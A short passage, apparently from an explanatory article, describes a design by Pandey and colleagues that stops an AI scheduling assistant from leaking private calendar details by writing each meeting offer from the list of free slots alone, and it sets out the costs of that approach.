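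Pandey and colleagues also describe preventing the leak without a monitor, by generating each offer from the permitted information alone. If the part of the system that writes the offer receives only a list of free slots, the reason another slot is busy cannot affect its choice. This requires an extra run of the model for each offer and gives up any legitimate benefit from the hidden details, such as leaving travel time after an appointment across town.
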